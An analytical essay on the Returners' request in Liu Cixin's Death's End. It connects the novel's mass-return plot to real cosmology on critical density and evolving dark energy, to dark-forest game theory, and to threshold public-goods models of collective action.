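# The Returners in Liu Cixin's Death's End: giving mass back so the universe can restart

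## The request to return mass at the end of Death's End

Near the end of Liu Cixin's novel *Death's End*, a message reaches civilizations that have shut themselves away in small private universes, which Liu calls "mini-universes" and many readers call "pocket universes". The senders, called the Returners, ask them to give back the matter they took from the ordinary universe (Liu's "great universe") to build these shelters. The Returners argue that without this matter, the ordinary universe cannot collapse and start again, and will keep expanding until everything in it dies.

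### The story before the message

*Death's End* was published in Chinese in 2010 and in Ken Liu's English translation in 2016. It is the last book in the trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, after *The Three-Body Problem* and *The Dark Forest*. In the first book, humans make contact with the Trisolarans, whose planet moves among three suns and has an unpredictable climate, and a Trisolaran fleet sets out to take the Earth. In the second, humans win a truce by threatening to broadcast the Trisolarans' position into space, which would also reveal Earth's. In the third, the truce breaks down, a human crew sends the broadcast, and unknown aliens destroy first the Trisolaran planet and later the Solar System.

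The threat works because the universe of these novels is what Liu calls a dark forest. It is full of civilizations that hide and that destroy any others they find, because they cannot risk waiting to learn the others' intentions.

Cheng Xin, the main character of the third book, is an aerospace engineer from the early twenty-first century who spends most of the story in hibernation and wakes for its crises. During one of them she becomes Swordholder, the person with the power to send the fatal broadcast. *Empathy, War, and Women*, an article in the SFRA Review, likens the post to mutually assured destruction because it protects Earth only while the enemy believes its holder has no mercy. The Trisolarans correctly judged that Cheng Xin would not press the button and attacked as soon as she took over. Yun Tianming is a university classmate who secretly loved her. Dying of cancer, he let an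 intelligence agency launch his brain towards the Trisolaran fleet, and the Trisolarans gave him a new body. Guan Yifan is an astronomer from *Gravity*, one of two starships whose crews later settled other planets.

### Universe 647 and the Returners

Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan meet on a planet of a star that Yun Tianming once bought for her. While they are away inspecting a neighbouring planet, a region of slowed light spreads through the system and traps their ship in orbit. They wake from hibernation sixteen days later, but 18,903,729 years have passed on the ground, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Death's End*. Yun Tianming arrived while they were away and died long ago, but he left Cheng Xin a present. The outline of a door appears, and Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan walk through it so that time cannot separate them again.

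The door opens onto an enclosed space of one square kilometre, with fields around a house. The Trisolarans built this space, called Universe 647. Sophon, a robot who once served as their envoy on Earth, comes out of the house and explains what Universe 647 is for. Time runs much faster in the great universe than inside, so the residents can wait there until the great universe collapses and begins again, then step out into the new one.

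They have good reason to prefer the new universe. Guan Yifan has already told Cheng Xin that interstellar wars have wrecked the current one, because some weapons work by removing dimensions of space. The universe started with ten dimensions, and one such weapon flattened the Solar System into two. A new Big Bang would undo the damage. McCombs and Springer, who discussed the trilogy for the review site Fiction Unbound, describe millions of civilizations waiting in mini-universes for a new "Edenic Age".

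The couple's stay lasts about a year, according to the timeline on Fandom, the fan encyclopedia. They plant crops, learn the Trisolaran language and read Trisolaran science, including a theory that the Big Bang required a precise amount of mass. Every mini-universe contains some of that mass, because its builders had to take it from the great universe. Then the Returners' broadcast arrives, in more than a million languages. The Returners ask the people hiding in mini-universes to return the mass so that the great universe can collapse. If they keep it, the great universe will never stop expanding, and McCombs and Springer explain that the mini-universes will die too.

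Another group in the novel also wants to restart the universe. In a passage set among the traces of alien ships, Guan Yifan tells Cheng Xin about the Zero-Homers, or Resetters, who may be one civilization or many. They plan to lower the universe to zero dimensions "and then beyond", like pushing a clock's hour hand past twelve, hoping that it will return to ten dimensions. TV Tropes, a fan wiki, describes the Returners' aim similarly, as restoring the universe to its original shape, free of the damage of war. The groups differ in method, since the Zero-Homers would finish the destruction that the wars began and need nobody's agreement to do it, while the Returners are asking others to give back mass they hold.

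Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan agree to the request. According to SuperSummary, they feel responsible for the fate of the universe, and Cheng Xin writes in the memoir that runs through the book that every civilization must eventually merge with the universe. They have Sophon look for a habitable planet outside Universe 647. Sophon and a crew of robots then throw the soil, plants, equipment and finally the house out onto the planet. This uncovers a spaceship, the air rushes out, and the three of them leave. They keep back only a few kilograms, consisting of a small computer and a sealed globe of water with fish in it. Liu does not reveal whether enough other civilizations do the same.

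### Why missing matter could prevent a collapse

The Russian physicist Alexander Friedmann showed in 1922 that, under general relativity, the fate of an expanding universe depends on its density. A Newtonian shortcut gives the same threshold in a few lines. Take a sphere of space with radius R and average density ρ. A galaxy on the edge of it recedes from the centre at speed HR, where H is the Hubble rate, the measure of how fast the universe is expanding. For each kilogram of galaxy, the energy of motion is ½H²R². To get away for good from the matter inside the sphere, that kilogram needs an energy of GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant and M, the mass inside, is (4/3)πR³ρ. The energy needed therefore comes to (4/3)πGρR². Set it equal to ½H²R², and R cancels:

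ρ = 3H²/(8πG)

This is the critical density, and it is the same for a sphere of any size because the radius cancels out. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) uses a Hubble rate of 67.46 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). At that rate the critical density is 8.5 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, or about five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.

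In a simplified universe containing only matter, the fate of the expansion depends on Ω, the actual density divided by the critical density. If Ω is 1 or less, expansion slows down but never stops. If Ω is greater than 1, distances grow by a further factor of Ω/(Ω − 1) before everything falls back together in a Big Crunch. At Ω = 1.01, for example, expansion reverses when distances reach 101 times their present size. If the builders of mini-universes removed 1 percent of the matter today without changing the speed of the galaxies, Ω would drop to 0.9999. The galaxies would then be moving slightly faster than escape speed and would never fall back. Removing any fraction of the matter larger than 1 − 1/Ω prevents the collapse.

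Returning the matter also works, if it happens early enough. The matter does not slow the expansion while it is missing, so returning it later has less effect. In the example above, it has to return before distances have grown about a hundredfold.

The mechanism works arithmetically, but general relativity has no process by which matter could leave the universe. The quantities are a bigger problem. If the soil of a one-square-kilometre mini-universe is a metre deep, it weighs about 1.5 billion kilograms. The observable universe contains around 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter. A trillion such mini-universes would hold roughly one part in 10³² of it, and losing that little would change the outcome only if the great universe's density exceeded the critical density by an even smaller margin. Either other civilizations built on a vastly larger scale than Yun Tianming's gift, or the balance was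 extremely fine to begin with. Liu addresses this with the theory about a "precise amount of mass".

### What dark energy changes

The real universe is far from that balance. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes the standard model of cosmology, in which ordinary matter makes up 4.9 percent of the universe's total mass and energy, and dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity, makes up another 26.8 percent. The total is about equal to the critical density, so the two kinds of matter together make up a little under a third of that density. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) gives a similar share, 0.325 with an uncertainty of about 0.03, based on the distribution of galaxies and the distortion of their images. This is equivalent to one and a half hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, whereas a universe containing only matter would need more than five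 to collapse.

The other 68.3 percent is dark energy, the name for whatever is making the expansion speed up, as two teams of astronomers discovered in 1998. Its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy that belongs to empty space and does not thin out as space grows. With a the size of the universe relative to today and H₀ today's Hubble rate, the expansion of a universe at the critical density then follows

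H²/H₀² = Ωₘ/a³ + Ω_Λ

where Ωₘ is the share of matter and Ω_Λ that of the constant. Expansion stops when the right-hand side reaches zero. The matter term shrinks towards nothing as a grows. With a positive constant the sum therefore never gets to zero, and expansion goes on forever. With a negative one it always gets there, however little matter there is.

The Returners' request makes physical sense only if dark energy is absent or fades to nothing. If the cosmological constant is negative, the universe will collapse whether or not anyone returns mass. If it is positive and as large as astronomers measure, returning mass has no realistic chance of stopping the expansion. A much denser universe could still stop expanding before dark energy took over, but at today's expansion rate its matter density would have to be about 5.6 times the critical density, some eighteen times what surveys find.

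In the past two years, it has become an open question whether dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping the positions and distances of almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) describes an analysis of DESI's first three years of data, which traces dark energy over the past 11 billion years. In that analysis, the universe's expansion is still accelerating, but dark energy is weakening. *Impact of a negative cosmological constant on the reconstruction of dark energy* (2026) gives the statistical preference for changing dark energy as 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, below the five that physicists usually require to claim a discovery.

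The Dark Energy Survey, which used a different telescope, in Chile, offers a partly independent check. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, 2026) describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and let it change as w₀ + wₐ(1 − a). A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. The survey's data alone depart from those values by 2.2 standard deviations. Adding DESI's galaxy map and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, gives w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63, a gap of 3.0 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, a gap that large would appear about once in 370 tries. When they left out each type of evidence in turn, the gap ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 standard deviations, so no single dataset accounts for it. They call this a "weak preference", which seems fair.

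*Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported in September on a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding white dwarfs that adds to the case that dark energy is changing. This does not mean that the expansion has begun to slow, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) covered work in June that confirmed the acceleration. Cosmologists remain split over the DESI result. Catherine Heymans of the University of Edinburgh told Schilling that she was "very convinced" by it. George Efstathiou of Cambridge noted that the team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and said he was even more confident that its interpretation is wrong.

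Even a solid detection that dark energy is weakening would not mean that the universe will collapse. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) describes three futures compatible with the DESI data. Dark energy may regain its strength, in which case the universe expands until it tears apart. It may fall close to zero but stay positive, in which case matter dominates again and the expansion keeps slowing but never reverses. Or it may turn negative, in which case the universe ends in a Big Crunch. The second future is closest to Liu's setting, because it leaves a universe of matter at almost exactly the critical density.

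Luu and colleagues estimate when the crunch would come by combining a negative cosmological constant with an axion field, a hypothetical ingredient whose positive energy currently outweighs the constant but is declining. With their best-fitting values, expansion stops in about 11 billion years, when distances are 1.69 times today's, and the universe ends about 20 billion years from now. However, the data are also consistent with a constant of zero. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found a 93.8 percent preference for dark energy becoming negative in the future, which may end in collapse. That percentage assumes one particular model of dark energy, so it is not the probability that the real universe will collapse.

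*Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026) describes a model in which, as in the novel, a small difference determines whether the universe collapses. Dark energy turns steadily into dark matter, and the universe expands forever if the strength of their interaction is 0.724 but collapses if it is 0.728.

A collapse alone would not be enough for the Returners, who also need a new Big Bang to follow it. Physicists have proposed such bounces, but Luu and colleagues treat the crunch as the end of the universe. Schilling calls even the crunch a "remote possibility". DESI has finished its map, and UKRI's *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring* gives 2027 as the expected date for the first dark energy results from the full five-year survey. Those results could establish that dark energy is fading without showing whether it will stop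 at zero or become negative.

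## Why civilizations in the novels strike first

The civilizations that receive the Returners' message have survived by hiding from one another and destroying any they found. In *The Dark Forest*, the sociologist Luo Ji works out why, using two axioms he learned from the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie. The first is that survival is every civilization's primary need. The second is that civilizations keep growing while the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

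Luo Ji adds two more ideas to these, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion. The chain of suspicion begins because a civilization cannot tell whether another is benevolent. As Zhang (2024) explains in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, it also cannot tell whether the other considers it benevolent, or what the other believes about its beliefs, and so on without end. A civilization that means no harm may therefore attack because it expects an attack. The technological explosion is the possibility that a civilization's technology will leap ahead in less time than a message takes to travel between stars, so even a primitive neighbour may soon be dangerous. Luo Ji concludes that every civilization is like an armed hunter in a dark forest, who has to stay hidden and shoot at any sign of life.

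The same novel gives a small example involving only humans. Five warships, each with about 2,000 people aboard, end up alone in deep space after the Trisolarans defeat Earth's fleet. Their commanders realize that each ship has a better chance of surviving if it attacks the others, and none can be sure what the others intend. One ship, *Natural Selection*, is seconds from firing when another ship hits it.

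### What follows from the axioms

Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilt Luo Ji's argument as a game and checked the theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. The two axioms alone do not produce a dark forest. Civilizations that put survival first and share a finite universe could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if some authority punished attackers, if attacks almost never worked, or if they were close enough to deal with each other often and retaliate for any breach. Ou's equations do not use the axiom about finite matter. Ou thinks competition for matter probably makes hostility more likely, but does not prove it.

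With Luo Ji's other assumptions added, the case for hiding is strong. Let M be the loss from extinction. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by d, and detection raises the chance of extinction by x, then hiding is better when

d × x × M > B + C

where B is the benefit of open contact and C is the cost of hiding. Suppose that 10 percent of civilizations are hostile and that their strikes work 70 percent of the time. A civilization that someone has found then has at least a 7 percent chance of dying. If it was safe before, and broadcasting makes detection just one percentage point more likely, hiding is still better as long as survival is worth more than about 1,430 times B + C.

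Noah Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that Liu ignores powerful telescopes, which would let advanced aliens find everyone anyway. This is a good objection, because under Ou's formula, civilizations have no reason to hide if hiding does not make detection less likely. Smith also asks who would do the killing if everyone were hiding, but a hidden civilization can still attack others.

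### When striking is the safer choice

Striking is harder to justify. Suppose that two civilizations have found each other, and that a strike by either succeeds with probability q. If a strike fails, the target learns where it came from and strikes back, again with probability q of success. Let r be the chance that the other side strikes and K the cost of striking. Ou gives these expected payoffs:

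Wait: −rqM

Strike: −(1 − q)qM − K

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds. One that strikes dies if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds. Striking is therefore better when

r > 1 − q + K/(qM)

Extinction is so much worse than the effort of launching a strike that the last term is close to zero, which leaves a threshold of about 1 − q. If strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, striking is the better choice only when the other side is more than 30 percent likely to strike. Valuing survival even more does not lower the threshold, because a failed strike also risks extinction.

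This makes the encounter a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best if everyone does it, but a hunter whose partners leave gets nothing. Waiting is like hunting the stag, and striking is like hunting the hare. Mutual waiting and mutual striking can both be equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides wait and survive if each expects the other to wait, but they both strike if each expects a strike.

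Some civilizations will strike regardless, and π is the chance that the other side is one of them. If p is the chance that the other side is hostile now, and γ the chance that a technological explosion makes an otherwise peaceful civilization a threat before anyone can check, then π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ). With both at 5 percent, π is just under 10 percent. Ou concedes that this treats any civilization able to destroy another as willing to do it.

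Now suppose that a civilization has no idea what a non-hostile opponent will do and gives it an even chance of striking. Then r is π + (1 − π)/2, which is above 1 − q when

q > (1 − π)/2

Game theorists call a choice "risk-dominant" if it does better when the other side is equally likely to make either choice. For π = 0.1, striking is risk-dominant when q is above 0.45. The table shows a civilization's chance of dying at three values of q, assuming π = 0.1 and that striking takes negligible resources.

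| Chance that a strike succeeds (q) | It strikes | It waits, and non-hostile opponents never strike | It waits, and they strike half the time | It waits, and they always strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 4% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 7% | 38.5% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 52.3% | 95% |

At q = 0.7, a civilization that strikes is three times as likely to die as one that waits, if non-hostile opponents hold back. If those opponents are as likely to strike as to hold back, waiting is nearly twice as dangerous as striking. At q = 0.95, striking is safer even if every non-hostile opponent holds back, so mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The weapons in the novels belong in the last row. The blog From the New World describes the one that flattens the Solar System as capable of "unstoppable destruction". Luo Ji's conclusion holds in Liu's universe largely because Liu gave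 it weapons that hardly ever fail.

The chain of suspicion matters less than Luo Ji thinks. If all civilizations have the same threshold for striking, 1 − q, either π is already above it and everyone strikes, or π is below it and suspicion never grows. Suspicion grows step by step only if their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so that some would strike at almost no risk. In that case, a civilization that sees a 10 percent risk of attack can reason that a peaceful neighbour sees the same risk and is 10 percent likely to strike out of fear. This raises its estimate to 19 percent, then to 27 percent, and after twenty rounds to 89 percent. Ou originally relied on this calculation, but corrected the argument in a revision in September.

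In one of Ou's simulations, a hundred civilizations live at random positions, and new ones copy the habits of survivors. With 10 percent of them hostile and q = 0.7, striking is risk-dominant by the formulas, yet the habit of striking almost disappeared in all twelve runs. The formulas assume that both sides have found each other, but in the simulation the target has usually not noticed the attacker. Such a target is not yet a threat, and striking it may reveal the attacker's position.

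In the other simulation, civilizations grow, differ in strength and use Ou's formulas to decide. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68 percent of those they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 percent of their equals. Removing all hostile civilizations made almost no difference. The strong attacked the weak because they lost almost nothing by doing so, and when Ou made the loss from each strike a hundred times larger, the strikes nearly stopped. This looks much more like the novels, in which far more advanced aliens destroy the Trisolaran planet and the Solar System.

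### Civilizations that nobody has seen

An attacker also has to worry about witnesses. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) argued that an attacker must be confident that it has identified its target, will hit it, will destroy it, and will not provoke a response from any other civilization. An attacker that is 95 percent sure of each of these four things still faces an 18.5 percent risk of punishment.

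In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Harvey Dam (September 2026) worked out how far this uncertainty weakens the case for striking. Dam assumes that no civilization can ever be certain it has found all its neighbours. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments Dam examined assume that the players know exactly who is there. One of these is Kuusela and Roy's *Higher Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), in which a strong civilization that expects to be overtaken by a growing one may attack it.

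Dam's worked example should favour striking, because a civilization has found a known aggressor that attacks it at every later time step with a 99 percent chance of success. The civilization's own strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, and it has a 90 percent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks. If nobody else interferes, then over the present step and the next two it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so the advantage of striking, m, is 0.722 steps.

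An unseen civilization can reverse this. In the worst case for striking, it destroys the aggressor anyway, then attacks the civilization if it struck and protects it if it did not. If a is the 90 percent chance of surviving a quiet step and n the number of later steps, striking is the better choice under every possible belief about the unseen only if the chance that any of them acts is no more than

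m / (m + a(n − 1))

For two later steps this is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. It falls to 0.398 over six later steps and to 0.039 over two hundred.

These figures do not show that striking is a mistake, because above the limit some beliefs about unseen civilizations still favour it, while others favour another choice. Arguments for restraint or collaboration face a similar limit, and Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". Ou's theorem still holds, since it covers two civilizations with no one watching. But Dam does show that facts about one neighbour are not enough to justify striking it, unless every alternative is known to be fatal.

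The low limit of 0.039 depends on a hidden protector who can keep a civilization almost perfectly safe for two hundred steps. If unseen civilizations never help, the limit is about 0.47 over two, six or two hundred steps. Distance also raises the limit, from 0.398 to 0.768 over six later steps if the nearest unseen civilization needs five steps to respond.

A strike that others witness can even protect the attacker. Dam constructs a case in which a civilization attacks a harmless neighbour and so reveals itself to a weak enemy, which attacks first and usually fails. A strong enemy, now less confident that the civilization will still be there, uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the civilization is alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it leaves its neighbour alone.

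### Safety and danger in numbers

In a Hobbesian trap, two sides that would both prefer peace attack out of mutual fear. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) applied a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact and concluded that attacking was risk-dominant, but that it might be premature to say humans should strike first. *Saved by the Dark Forest* (Jebari and Asker, 2024) replied that two civilizations are unlikely to be the only ones. Discovering one near us would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something may be preventing them from attacking. If each side then assumes that the other is unlikely to attack, they avoid the trap.

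Jebari and Asker leave open what this mechanism is, and in Ou's model its strength matters a great deal. At q = 0.7, a civilization can reasonably wait if it thinks the other side is less than 30 percent likely to strike, but at q = 0.99 it has to think the chance is below 1 percent. In the novels, someone destroys the Trisolaran planet after the human broadcast, which is evidence against such a mechanism, so the argument seems more promising for the real universe than for Liu's.

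The presence of more civilizations can also make each one less likely to strike without making the target much safer. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) treats the strike on an exposed planet as a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice, but each would prefer that someone else make it.

Suppose every civilization that sees the planet gains v from its destruction and loses c by striking. A civilization that strikes ends up with v − c. One that doesn't strike gets v if another civilization does, and nothing otherwise. If all of them strike with the same probability, striking and not striking must be equally good, so the chance that nobody else strikes is c/v.

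Suppose an observer's loss from striking, c, is a tenth of its gain from the planet's destruction, v. With two observers, each strikes with a probability of 90 percent, and the planet has a 1 percent chance of escaping. With ten, each strikes with a probability of only 23 percent, but the planet's chance of escaping is still just 8 percent. Adding more observers never raises that chance above 10 percent, because the probability of at least one strike falls only towards 1 − c/v. This helps explain why exposure is so deadly in the novels even if most civilizations would rather not fire. However, the result depends on the assumption that every observer wants the planet gone.

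### No enforcement and no proof of good intentions

Two of the conditions that lead civilizations to strike first also affect the Returners' request. One is that the novels contain no authority that can enforce an agreement. Even imperfect enforcement would be enough in Ou's model, where waiting is always better than striking if an authority destroys attackers with a probability of at least q², or 49 percent when q = 0.7.

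The other is that civilizations cannot verify each other's intentions. A promise of peace proves nothing, because a hostile civilization would make the same promise. A signal can distinguish the two only if a peaceful civilization would accept what it must give up to gain trust and a hostile one would not. The novels contain such a signal. Aliens use regions of slowed light, like the one that trapped Cheng Xin's ship, to show benevolence, as From the New World points out. A civilization that surrounds itself with slowed light cannot get out to attack anyone, and an aggressor would not want to accept that limit.

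The Returners cannot offer comparable proof that others will cooperate. A civilization in a mini-universe cannot force the others to return their mass, and it must decide whether to give up its own shelter without knowing what they will do.

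## Returning mass as a collective-action problem

A collective-action problem arises when a group needs its members to do something that each would rather leave to the others. Navarro and Pereau say the games underlying Liu's cosmic sociology include a "big bang game", along with games of survival, deterrence and first contact. A simple model of the Returners' request, separate from theirs, shows the difficulty.

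Suppose that N civilizations each hold a mini-universe of the same mass, and that the great universe restarts only if at least T of them return that mass. Each decides once, without seeing what the others do. A Keeper is a civilization that ignores the Returners' request. A civilization that returns its mass can live on in the great universe for a while, as Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan do, but it gives up the shelter from which it could have entered the next universe.

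### What each civilization wants

Suppose a civilization cares only about its own survival and expects its mini-universe to last whatever happens outside. If it returned the mass, it would lose its shelter and gain nothing. If all civilizations are like this, they all keep their mass.

In the novel, however, the mini-universes also die if the great universe never restarts. A selfish civilization therefore needs others to return their mass, but keeping its own is never the worse choice. A Keeper enters the next universe if enough others return their mass, and if too few do, it dies whether or not it returns its own. But if every civilization keeps its mass, the great universe never restarts and all of them die.

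Suppose that 9,900 out of 10,000 civilizations must return their mass for the universe to restart. If exactly 9,900 do, the other 100 survive, and the 9,900 are no worse off, because they would have died without a restart anyway. The civilizations could draw lots for the 100 places, which would give each a 1 percent chance of survival instead of none, but nobody can enforce the result. If all the other losers comply, a loser that cheats prevents the restart and dies in its mini-universe, so it gains nothing. But if there is any chance that a winner will return its mass by mistake, cheating becomes the better choice, because the restart could then happen without the cheater's mass.

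A civilization may also value a new universe that it will never see. Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan seem to, since they feel responsible for the universe's fate. For such civilizations, the restart is a threshold public good, a benefit open to all that appears only if total contributions reach a set level. Let b be the value a civilization places on a new universe existing, and s the extra value it places on having its own place there.

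| Other civilizations that return their mass | Value of keeping | Value of returning |
|---|---|---|
| T or more | b + s | b |
| T − 1 | 0 | b |
| Fewer than T − 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, a Keeper is a free rider, meaning that it enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it. In the middle row, the civilization's contribution is pivotal, because the others would miss the threshold without it. Returning pays when the chance of being pivotal times the benefit exceeds the expected cost. The cost is s times the chance that enough others return their mass anyway, since a place in the next universe is worth something only if there is one. Returning is therefore better when

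P(exactly T − 1 others return) × b > P(at least T others return) × s

Setting b to zero gives the selfish civilization again, and the condition then never holds.

### Ten thousand civilizations

If 10,000 civilizations each have an independent 0.999 probability of returning their mass, and all of them must do so, the chance of a restart is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. A single Keeper stops the restart, so no civilization can gain by free riding, and any that cares at all about a new universe should return its mass. But on average ten won't, perhaps because they don't believe the message or their equipment fails. For an even chance of a restart, each civilization would have to be 99.993 percent reliable.

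If 99 percent is enough, the universe can restart with up to 100 Keepers. There are usually about ten, so the restart is practically certain. One civilization's choice decides the outcome only if exactly 100 of the other 9,999 keep their mass, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. Returning makes sense only for a civilization that values the new universe some 10⁶² times as much as its own place in it. Any other civilization does better by keeping its mass, and if they all realize this, the return rate will not stay at 99.9 percent.

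But the return rate doesn't have to fall to zero. As more civilizations keep their mass, the restart becomes less certain and each contribution matters more. At some return rate the two sides of the condition are equal, so a civilization has no reason to prefer either choice. The table shows that rate for three values of b relative to s, still with 10,000 civilizations and a threshold of 99 percent.

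| Value of a new universe relative to one's own place in it (b/s) | Probability that each returns its mass | Chance of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.04% | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| 10 | 98.97% | 43% |
| 100 | 99.16% | 96% |

The return rates differ only slightly, but at the lowest, about 196 civilizations keep their mass, nearly twice the limit for a restart. Free riding does not always prevent the restart. The outcome depends on how much civilizations care about a universe without themselves in it, and caring about it as much as about their own survival is far from enough.

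Every civilization keeping its mass is also an equilibrium, because one civilization's mass makes no difference if nobody else returns any. An arrangement in which 9,900 particular civilizations return their mass would also hold if each valued the new universe at all, since the restart would need every one of them. But someone would have to choose the 9,900, and the restart would fail if even one of them did not return its mass.

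Uncertainty about the threshold can help. Suppose civilizations think the number required is equally likely to be anything from 9,001 to 10,000, and each of the others returns its mass with a probability of 0.999, as before. However many of the others return their mass, there is a one in a thousand chance that they fall exactly one short of the threshold. Returning is then worthwhile for a civilization that values the new universe about 990 times as much as its own place in it. That ratio is still high, but it is far below 10⁶².

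A civilization's incentive to return mass also depends on how much it holds. If the restart needs 99 percent of the missing mass, a civilization that holds 2 percent of it cannot free ride, because the restart will fail without its share. The smallest holders have the best excuse for keeping their mass, since it is the least likely to decide whether the restart happens.

### Many powers and no government

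Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses a similar problem. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it. A new universe that its contributors will never enter is a good example.

In the essay, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can use it for something only they value or for something everyone values, but each cares a thousand times more about the private use. If they all switch to the shared use, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which leaves them a thousand times better off. But each would prefer to keep the private use while the others switch. Governments have usually solved such problems with taxes, and Forethought warns against a future with millions of independent powers and nothing to compel contributions, which is the situation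 of the civilizations in the mini-universes.

The usual voluntary substitute is an assurance contract, in which people agree to contribute only if enough others sign. The Returners' request works much like one, though without a formal contract. If a civilization returns its mass and the restart fails, it loses only a shelter that was doomed anyway. A civilization that believes the warning about mini-universes therefore has no reason to fear contributing in vain, but the temptation to let others contribute remains.

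Forethought finds the same trade-off that the 10,000 civilizations face. A contract that everyone must sign fails if one person refuses, while one that needs only 90 percent gives each person a reason not to sign. In one example, 1,000 people can each sign up to pay $1 towards a shared good that will be worth $9 to each of them if 900 sign. At the equilibrium where people are indifferent between signing and not signing, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract succeeds only about 33 percent of the time. With 100 million people and a benefit of $900 each for the same $1, the chance of success is 0.001 percent. Raising the benefit a hundredfold increases that chance to 99 percent.

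Forethought argues that compensating people who sign a contract that fails would barely help, because free riders hope the contract will succeed without them. The essay cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that some kinds of one-shot voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes. The proof doesn't cover schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has contributed so far, so one of those might work.

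If the Returners kept a running count of returned mass, the last civilizations could see whether the restart still required their share. But the count would also give every civilization a reason to wait and see how much the others returned.

### A laboratory test

An experiment with repeated rounds suggests that feedback alone is not enough. In *Sustainability as a dynamic game* (2025), Buechel, Dubois and colleagues had 282 people play online for money in January 2022. Each player started with 100 points. In every round, players decided how many points to keep as earnings and how many to put into an account that maintained the supply. If contributions reached a threshold, everyone received the same number of points in the next round. If they fell short, the next allowance shrank in proportion and never recovered. After each round, the game had a 65 percent chance of continuing.

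In the baseline version, groups of four had to contribute half their points. Another 32 groups of four had to contribute only a quarter, and 30 people played alone with a threshold of one half. Below the threshold, each point a lone player contributes adds two points to that player's next allowance. In a baseline group, each point adds only half a point to each member's next allowance, so the contributor gives up the whole point and gets a quarter of the benefit.

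Standard theory predicts that if players care only about their own earnings, baseline groups will contribute nothing and lone players will contribute exactly the threshold. With the lower threshold, both outcomes are equilibria. The table gives averages over the first five rounds of six games, except the last row, which shows how often players met the threshold in all five rounds.

| | Four players, threshold 50% | Four players, threshold 25% | One player, threshold 50% |
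|---|---|---|---|
| Individual choices close to the threshold share | 24% | 32% | 48% |
| Individual choices close to zero | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| Rounds in which contributions met the threshold | 37% | 62% | 67% |
| Games in which they met it in all five rounds | 11% | 22% | 34% |

Having to depend on others halved the share of choices close to the efficient level. That supports the pessimistic view of the Returners' request, although people were much less selfish than the theory predicts. Only 12 percent of choices in the baseline groups were close to zero. The players earned an average of £7.80, so I would not expect either figure to transfer to civilizations facing extinction.

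The effect of a lower threshold applies least to the Returners. In the experiment, a lower threshold reduced what each player had to give up and made cooperation an equilibrium. For the Returners, it reduces the number of civilizations that must contribute, but each of those still has to give up its whole mini-universe. Players below the threshold could also slow the decline with partial contributions, whereas the universe does not restart at all if the returned mass falls just short.

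The lone players missed the threshold in a third of the rounds, even though they had nobody to free ride on and every reason to meet it. A restart that needed every one of 10,000 civilizations would almost certainly fail even at a small fraction of that error rate.

### What the broadcast can do

The Returners cannot compel anyone, but their message can create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Because the message is broadcast in more than a million languages, it is plainly meant for everyone, and any civilization that receives it can infer that a great many others have too. A civilization that received a private message would not know whether the others had heard.

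The broadcast helps most when every contribution is necessary, because a civilization that wants a new universe then needs only some hope that the others know what to do. If there is room for free riders, the broadcast can backfire, because a civilization that expects a strong response has less reason to add to it. Promises to return mass are no easier to verify than promises of peace, and a civilization that believes them may likewise conclude that the restart does not need its mass.

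### Choices that go together

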